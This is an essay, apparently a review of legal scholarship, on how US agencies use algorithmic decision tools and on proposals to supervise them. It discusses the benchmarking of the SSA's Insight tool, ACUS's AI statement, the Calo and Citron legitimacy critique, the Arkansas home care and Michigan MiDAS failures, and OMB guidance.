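The agency chose the 1,000 at random, so the two groups should contain similar claimants and judges, and the tool is the most likely explanation for the difference. At the 15 percent rate, reviewers would have sent back 1,350 of the 9,000 decisions, so Insight seems to have prevented about 270 returns. In a sample of this size, some of the difference could still be due to chance. The usual 95 percent margin puts the true improvement between 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points, so the tool probably helps, but perhaps not by much. Withholding Insight from the 1,000 also meant that reviewers sent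 back about 30 decisions that would otherwise have been right the first time.

If the rates had been reversed, the agency would have learned that the tool was misleading its judges. It could also compare results across groups of claimants to see whether an overall improvement concealed harm to some of them.

The method can't detect a mistake that people and software both make. Insight checks claimants' impairments against the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which dates from 1991. Suppose the dictionary lists a job that has since disappeared, and judges with and without Insight wrongly deny 4 percent of claims on the ground that the applicant could do that job. About 40 of these denials would be in the sample and 360 among the other cases. Because the rate is the same in both groups, the gap between 15 and 12 percent would not change. If the reviewers also trust the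 dictionary, they would not send the 400 denials back, and the mistake would not show up in either figure.

Engstrom and Ho recognize a version of this problem. Judges who have worked with Insight may learn to look for the errors it flags and stop looking for others, even when it is switched off. Engstrom and Ho recommend including people with long experience from before the tool arrived. That would work until those people retired, but it would not catch mistakes older than the tool. Models trained on past decisions are especially likely to repeat such mistakes. To find them, an agency needs cases with independently established answers, like the imaginary cases that Citron wanted outside experts to write.

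The reviewers may also have reasons to distort the comparison. A judge who fears for her job might take extra care over the cases she decides without the tool, and a judge who likes the tool might take less. Engstrom and Ho reply that extra care would at least turn up errors that the tool could be trained to catch, and that reviewers working in teams would find it harder to cheat.

In enforcement, benchmarking would mean investigating some firms without consulting their risk scores. This may be the best way to discover what the SEC's models miss, because investigators otherwise have little reason to look closely at a firm with a low score. Benchmarking would also keep officials practiced at doing the work themselves and give agencies a standard for holding contractors accountable when they will not reveal how their software works.

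Congress or the president could require benchmarking, and courts could treat decisions made with an untested tool as arbitrary and capricious. Agencies could also benchmark voluntarily, but Engstrom and Ho do not expect many to, because an agency gains more from advertising a success than from looking for a failure. They leave open how many cases to set aside, how often to repeat the benchmarking and who should staff it.

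Benchmarking is the strongest of the three proposals because it produces evidence that commenters, judges and oversight boards would otherwise lack. It does less for an individual claimant, because the agency could tell her that its tool reduces errors by a fifth and still be unable to explain why it denied her claim.

### Statement #20 and its defense

The report opens with a disclaimer that its views and recommendations belong to its authors, so ACUS did not endorse them by publishing it. ACUS gave its own advice in Statement #20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which its assembly approved in December 2020.

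ACUS deputy research director Mark Thomson and senior fellow John Cooney explained the ACUS Statement in The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*, writing for themselves and not for ACUS. A committee of several dozen ACUS members and outside experts met four times to draft the Statement, drawing on *Government by Algorithm* and Coglianese's framework report. The ten-page Statement covers nine topics: openness about how a tool works, bias, the agency's technical skills, how it buys or builds its tools, the data those tools use, privacy, security, "decisional authority" and oversight. For each, ACUS identifies risks and suggests ways to reduce them.

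"Decisional authority" means how much of a decision an agency leaves to software, the issue that most divides legal scholars. ACUS warns that officials may trust a tool too much and that the public may object to software making certain decisions. It offers no test for when an agency has handed over too much and does not say how to weigh these risks against efficiency or predictability.

Thomson and Cooney expected some readers to want more definite guidance on whether and how agencies should use particular tools. That wish is partly justified, because an agency could follow the advice by considering all nine topics and still adopt a harmful tool. It could also follow the advice without benchmarking anything.

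They answer in The Regulatory Review that the committee deliberately held back from advising on particular tools. AI was changing so fast, they argue, that such advice would soon be out of date, while principles such as accountability and giving reasons would last. They also regard the trade-offs as policy questions for each agency to settle, because agencies differ in their purposes and constraints.

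The concern that recommendations would become dated is a good reason not to recommend a particular kind of model, but a weaker reason not to recommend procedures. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues still cited Citron's twelve-year-old proposal to test software before launch. Setting aside a random sample of cases does not depend on the technology either. The argument that agencies differ is stronger, since a tool that sorts mail needs fewer safeguards than one that denies benefits. But ACUS could have recommended minimum safeguards for the second kind and let agencies decide for the first. Its advice is not binding, so an agency with a good reason to depart from it could have done so.

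ACUS lists ten comments on the Statement, seven of them from its own members, officials and advisers. In one of the seven, *Comment from Special Counsel Jeffrey S. Lubbers*, Lubbers (2020) did not object to the general approach but suggested wording changes. He asked how the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts agencies' collection of information from the public, would affect data collection for AI, and whether inspectors general counted as internal or external overseers.

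ACUS's later recommendations on AI address more specific tasks, but agencies may still decline to follow them. In its December 2024 recommendation on enforcement, printed in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), ACUS contrasted the Statement with the "specific recommendations" it had since made on using algorithms to review regulations, manage public comments and provide guidance to the public. ACUS adopted eleven more recommendations between June 2025 and June 2026. Judging by their titles in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2025), Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Adopts Four New Recommendations at 84th Plenary Session* and ACUS (2026), none was about AI.

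## Calo and Citron's legitimacy objection and the replies to it

Engstrom and colleagues proposed ways to supervise government software, and ACUS listed what an agency should consider before adopting it. Both assume that a careful enough agency can automate its work and keep its authority. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and Citron challenge that assumption in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argue that automation can weaken the case for having agencies at all.

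### Why agencies hold power

Their first premise is that agencies exist because they can develop expertise and adapt in ways Congress cannot. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and divides the work of making, enforcing and interpreting law among three branches, yet a single agency often does all three. Courts have accepted this for practical reasons. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress could not do its job in a complex society without delegating. A few hundred legislators cannot master rail travel, disease control and nuclear energy, but an agency can specialize in one field and adjust its policies to new conditions and unusual cases. Judges defer to agencies for much the same reason.

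The second premise is that agencies can lose both qualities when they automate. Officials who buy software they do not understand cannot explain its decisions or easily adjust it when the science or the budget changes. Calo and Citron conclude that an agency that automates in this way weakens its claim to delegated power, because Congress could hire the software company itself if nobody at the agency contributes any judgment.

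Calo and Citron give the same answer to Coglianese and Lehr, who argued that a model's precise goal satisfies the nondelegation doctrine. They doubt that giving a computer a quantity to maximize is like giving officials an instruction. They also accuse Coglianese and Lehr of confusing the legal test with the reasons behind it. Courts ask little of Congress because they expect experts to fill in the details, so a delegation could still pass the test even if experts no longer did so.

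### Home care in Arkansas

The evidence comes mostly from lawsuits, and the fullest example is the Arkansas home care program. Before 2016, nurses interviewed disabled Medicaid recipients who lived at home, completed a 286-question survey and set each person's weekly hours of care, up to 56. The state then replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition, expecting it to be cheaper and more impartial. A software vendor implemented the algorithm, which sorted people into 23 categories that determined their hours. Nobody could move to another category, even if their needs changed.

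The algorithm often produced absurd results. It treated a person whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems, and it gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. It left about 47 percent of recipients worse off. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued in federal court on behalf of people whose hours of care had fallen by an average of 43 percent. Some had spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet.

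During the trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, who wrote the algorithm, to work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake, which nobody at the agency had noticed. He said there were probably others but offered no systematic way to find them. The federal judge barred the agency from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

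The case strongly supports the premise about flexibility, since a nurse could respond to an unusual patient in ways that fixed categories did not allow. The evidence about expertise is more mixed. Fries understood the algorithm well enough to find the error once someone asked him to look. De Liban, without help from the state's technical staff, found many more by comparing the code and its handbook with the cases of over 150 clients. The agency had given up its nurses' knowledge without gaining anyone who knew what Fries or De Liban knew. Calo and Citron accept that officials could learn to understand their systems, but after two decades of evidence they doubt that officials will.

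Calo and Citron also concede that cases which reach court are probably among the worst, and that most of their cases involve states. They assume that federal agencies have similar problems. *Government by Algorithm* gives some reason to doubt this, because agency staff had built about half of the federal tools it found. Calo and Citron cite that finding in one footnote and cite the report in two others for facts about federal use of AI, but they never criticize it.

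### Tools that strengthen an agency

Calo and Citron accept that agencies should exist and use computers, but they argue that an agency should adopt a tool only if it strengthens the agency's claim to be better placed than the legislature to govern. They mention a police department in North Carolina that used machine learning to identify officers at risk of misconduct, and a proposal for courts to use machine translation when interpreters are scarce.

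Calo and Citron are most interested in models of how policies might work. In 1959 the political economist Charles Lindblom argued that officials could not compare every possible policy against every relevant value, so they had to "muddle through," taking one small step and watching what happened. Calo and Citron think computers now let officials simulate more of the consequences before they act, as public health and weather agencies already do. This resembles the simulation that Coglianese and Lehr imagined for workplace safety, except that their program selected the rule. Calo and Citron would leave that decision to an official who knows the field.

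Calo and Citron admit that the line between good and bad tools is hard to draw. Officials may also defer to a faulty model. Their test is also hard to apply when expertise and accuracy conflict. Suppose that nurses set the wrong hours for 15 of every 100 patients, while a program nobody can explain gets only 5 wrong. The program displaces expert judgment, but ten more people receive the right care. Asking whether the tool strengthens the agency does not settle which effect should count for more.

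### Expertise and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object to the first premise. They distinguish the right to hold power from skill in using it. A skilled investor might manage a reckless friend's savings far better than the friend does, but that does not entitle the investor to take over the account.

Stone and Mittelstadt name Calo and Citron among the scholars who confuse whether an agency has the right to decide with how well it uses its power. If expertise made power legitimate, an agency could become legitimate by training its staff and reducing its errors, even if no one had given it the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt describe Calo and Citron's argument as resting on efficiency and expertise, while the published article relies on expertise and flexibility. The difference does not matter much, because flexibility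 also concerns how well an agency uses its power.

The objection is philosophically sound but only slightly weakens the legal argument. Agencies hold power because an elected legislature delegated it to them, and courts allow the delegation because agencies have expertise. Suppose the reckless friend hired the investor for his skill, and he then handed her account to a program he did not understand. She would have good reason to fire him, even though his authority had always come from her. An agency's loss of expertise can undermine its delegation in the same way.

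Stone and Mittelstadt consider three other sources of legitimacy. Consent requires a reasonable alternative, which someone who depends on Medicaid rarely has. Reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept are usually too general to settle practical questions, such as how many people a court should wrongly jail to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorization, which gives citizens equal influence over collective decisions. They think it matters most where automation gives power to someone new, such as an outside company.

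In Arkansas, this would shift attention from whether officials understood the algorithm to who had authorized a nonprofit and a vendor to help decide how the state divided up care. The state court that stopped the program came close to this question when it objected that the agency had not told the public during rulemaking that software would replace human decision-makers. But notice and comment falls well short of equal influence, because the agency can read every comment and still do what it had planned.

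### In-house expertise and its cost

Christopher Walker, a scholar of administrative law, connected the legitimacy argument to the ACUS report before either side did. He discussed Calo and Citron's forthcoming article in his September 2020 review of *Government by Algorithm* for the online journal Jotwell. He praises the report throughout and notes that it urges agencies to develop their own technical staff and infrastructure even when they buy software from outside. An agency that does this keeps some of the expertise Calo and Citron fear it will lose.

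It is also better able to reject a tool. The patent office built a search program called Sigma, and a pilot showed that it improved efficiency only for examiners with a computer science background. The office did not adopt Sigma across the agency.

Walker sees money as the main obstacle. Most agencies experimenting with AI had substantial resources, while those handling immigration and veterans' affairs seemed to be doing little with it. An agency with a small budget will be tempted to buy an off-the-shelf product, which poses a greater risk to legitimacy, and some cannot afford even that. He recommends that more agencies "borrow" by working with noncommercial partners and other agencies, or by sponsoring competitions. Calo and Citron also point to funding, blaming legislatures for underfunding agencies until they automate to save money. In-house expertise is therefore a good answer to their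 objection mainly for the agencies that can pay for it.

### Too permissive, too procedural or too slow

Critics of the kind of approach ACUS took disagree about what is wrong with it, and few of them mention ACUS.

Some scholars and activists want a ban or moratorium on government automation until its faults are fixed. Calo and Citron do not go that far. When they criticize the case for automation, they name Coglianese and Lehr's 2017 article, not the ACUS report or Statement.

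Calo and Citron criticize most of the legal literature, including their own earlier work, for treating legitimacy as a matter of procedure. Scholars notice that a machine has displaced a safeguard, such as a hearing, and look for a way to restore it. But even perfect due process would not bring back the judgment of the nurses in Arkansas. Applying this criticism to *Government by Algorithm* is an inference, since Calo and Citron do not do so themselves. It fits the report's proposals for public comment and oversight boards fairly well, but fits its call for technical staff much less.

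Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, worries about the opposite problem. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that procedures meant to restrain government can stop it from achieving anything, even when its aims are progressive. He was writing about administrative law in general, before the ACUS report came out, but his argument also applies to the report. If an agency had to take comments on every tool, satisfy a board and then defend itself in court, well-funded opponents would get several chances to delay it, and cautious officials would have good reason to keep the old system. Engstrom and colleagues avoided some of these problems by not calling for public comment on every tool.

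Bagley's concern makes it hard to satisfy all these critics at once. More hearings and comment periods would address the complaint that agencies have too much freedom, but would slow agencies down without making their staff more expert.

### Engstrom's "realist" reply

The fullest reply from a co-author of the report is David Engstrom's *The Automated State* (2024), an essay he developed from a 2021 lecture. Engstrom answers critics of government AI in general and calls his position "realist," though he expects some of them to call it an apologist's.

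He disputes one of Calo and Citron's claims, that automation exchanges possible human bias for guaranteed systemic bias. He replies that human bias is widespread too and that a central system can spread a correction as widely as a mistake. He does not discuss their argument about expertise, so the two sides have not really debated it.

Engstrom first argues that AI both causes and corrects errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Critics fear that it repeats the bias of past investigations, which fell heavily on Black families, but the human process was also biased. The county shows the risk scores to the staff who handle calls but not to the caseworkers who visit homes, so that a high score does not itself lead to a child's removal.

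He adds that many of the notorious failures involved crude if-then programs at agencies that lacked the money or expertise to supervise them. This is a fair criticism of people who blame machine learning for every failure. It also brings him closer to Calo and Citron than he acknowledges, because they worry about agencies that cannot supervise their software.

Second, Engstrom argues that public law has never demanded full transparency. Courts generally accept an agency's scientific model if it is reasonably related to the data, and notice and comment does not usually require an agency to publish its code. The Social Security Administration defended its grid of available jobs partly by citing its staff's long experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the grid. Engstrom argues that agencies would avoid better tools if judges demanded extensive testing of algorithms but not of experienced officials.

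That is a strong argument against special rules for software, but the grid is an awkward example for it. The agency drew on its experience to make the table, and its staff could explain every row, whereas the Arkansas officials could not explain their algorithm at all. The grid suggests that an agency can put its expertise into a rule without losing it. This answers the broadest version of Calo and Citron's argument but not their worst cases.

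### His proposals for adapting the law

Engstrom wants more research on how ordinary agencies design and supervise their tools before anyone settles on legal reforms. He then explores three ways courts could adapt existing law.

One option is to relax *Heckler v. Chaney*, as he and Ho suggested in 2020, so that courts could review more enforcement choices. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Supreme Court reaffirmed that people whom the government is not prosecuting generally lack standing to challenge its prosecution policies. Relaxing *Chaney* would not remove that barrier. And if courts relaxed *Chaney* only for algorithms, agencies might stop using algorithms.

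Another is a test that he and Ho had also raised, under which a tool needs notice and comment only if it makes the decision itself or staff must follow it. Under this test, the Arkansas program would need public comment, but Insight, which checks draft disability decisions, would not. The test is easy to state, but an agency could escape it by having an official approve each result, and Citron's evidence on automation bias suggests that many such officials would just agree with the tool. Requiring comment would also make tools harder to update, because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to change an existing one.

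The third possibility is for courts to defer more to an agency's software-aided decisions if the agency followed current good practice in designing, testing and monitoring the tool. This would encourage care throughout the tool's life, whereas most legal checks come before launch or after someone has been harmed. Engstrom concedes that the end of *Chevron* weakened the idea's legal basis and that agencies might treat good practice as a checklist.

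### "Litigated, not legislated"

These proposals matter more if Engstrom is right that accountability for most government AI will be "litigated, not legislated." He makes exceptions for facial recognition and for especially worrying uses such as criminal risk scores. Elsewhere, he expects legislatures to struggle even to define what they are regulating. A New York City task force spent weeks on whether Excel spreadsheets counted as automated decision systems. Connecticut did pass a law requiring agencies to assess AI for bias, but it would miss many crude systems because it covers only advanced ones.

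Michigan offers some support for the forecast. Its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse at least 34,000 people of fraud in two years, and seized wages and tax refunds. Calo and Citron put the program's error rate at 85 percent in one passage and at least 90 percent in another, while the agency's own review reversed 64 percent of the cases. The program failed badly by any of these figures. Almost nine years after MiDAS began, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations.

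At the federal level, the forecast leaves out the White House. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It required agencies to test and monitor AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using tools that did not comply. A new administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which for "high-impact" AI kept requirements for testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies' chief AI officers can waive these requirements.

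The memos are neither court rulings nor statutes, although Congress told the budget office in 2020 to issue guidance on AI. They go further than ACUS's Statement because they instruct agencies rather than just advise them. But they do not govern state programs like those in Arkansas and Michigan, and a president can withdraw them. Engstrom rightly doubted that legislatures would write detailed rules for most government AI, but wrongly expected the job to fall mainly to judges as a result.

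### The Georgetown plan for new law

In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of existing law. They think the law should change where it conflicts with their proposals. Their concept paper, published at Georgetown in May, cites the ACUS report as background on agencies' use of AI and does not criticize it.

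They agree with Calo and Citron that an agency's legitimacy depends partly on whether it acts consistently with the reasons for creating it. But they doubt that neutral expertise can still provide those reasons when so many people use claims of expertise as a weapon. They ask instead whether an agency explains itself clearly, treats people with care and respect, and faces consequences when it abuses its power.

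They share Bagley's fear of paralysis. They write that Congress could let individuals challenge a system's design, data and purchase, but that the resulting delays would hurt people who need benefits. They would instead make agencies responsible for finding errors. Each month an agency would report how its approval rates differed between groups. Human experts would review a sample of cases without seeing the software's answers, much as in Engstrom and Ho's prospective benchmarking. The agency would also examine most appeals together to find patterns, and correct every affected case once it found a fault.

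Suppose a program wrongly cuts the care hours of 200 amputees, and 10 of them appeal and win. Ordinary appeals would restore care to only those 10. Under the Georgetown plan, the agency would have to notice what the appeals had in common, recalculate the hours of all 200 and apologize to them. This is much closer to what De Liban did for his clients than to a traditional hearing.

A claimant could also speak to a trained representative, who would explain the process but could not change a decision. Coglianese's proposal for human contact left it unclear what a sympathetic official could do for a claimant who was right. This representative could at least report troubling cases to the people responsible for repairing the system. Agency leaders would also have to go through their own agencies' automated processes.

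Cohen and colleagues propose outside supervision by an Office of Government Integrity that could inspect agencies' systems without altering them or seeing citizens' personal data. It would report abuses to the White House, Congress and the public, but could not stop a program. It would have better information than the oversight board that Engstrom and Ho suggested but, like that board, would depend on others to act.

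The plan's main weakness is that much of it needs Congress to act, and Cohen and colleagues set aside its costs and possible legal challenges. An agency could probably begin the monthly reports and blind reviews without a new statute. Reopening thousands of closed cases would be harder because the agency might lack the authority and would have to find the money to pay everyone it had wrongly turned down.
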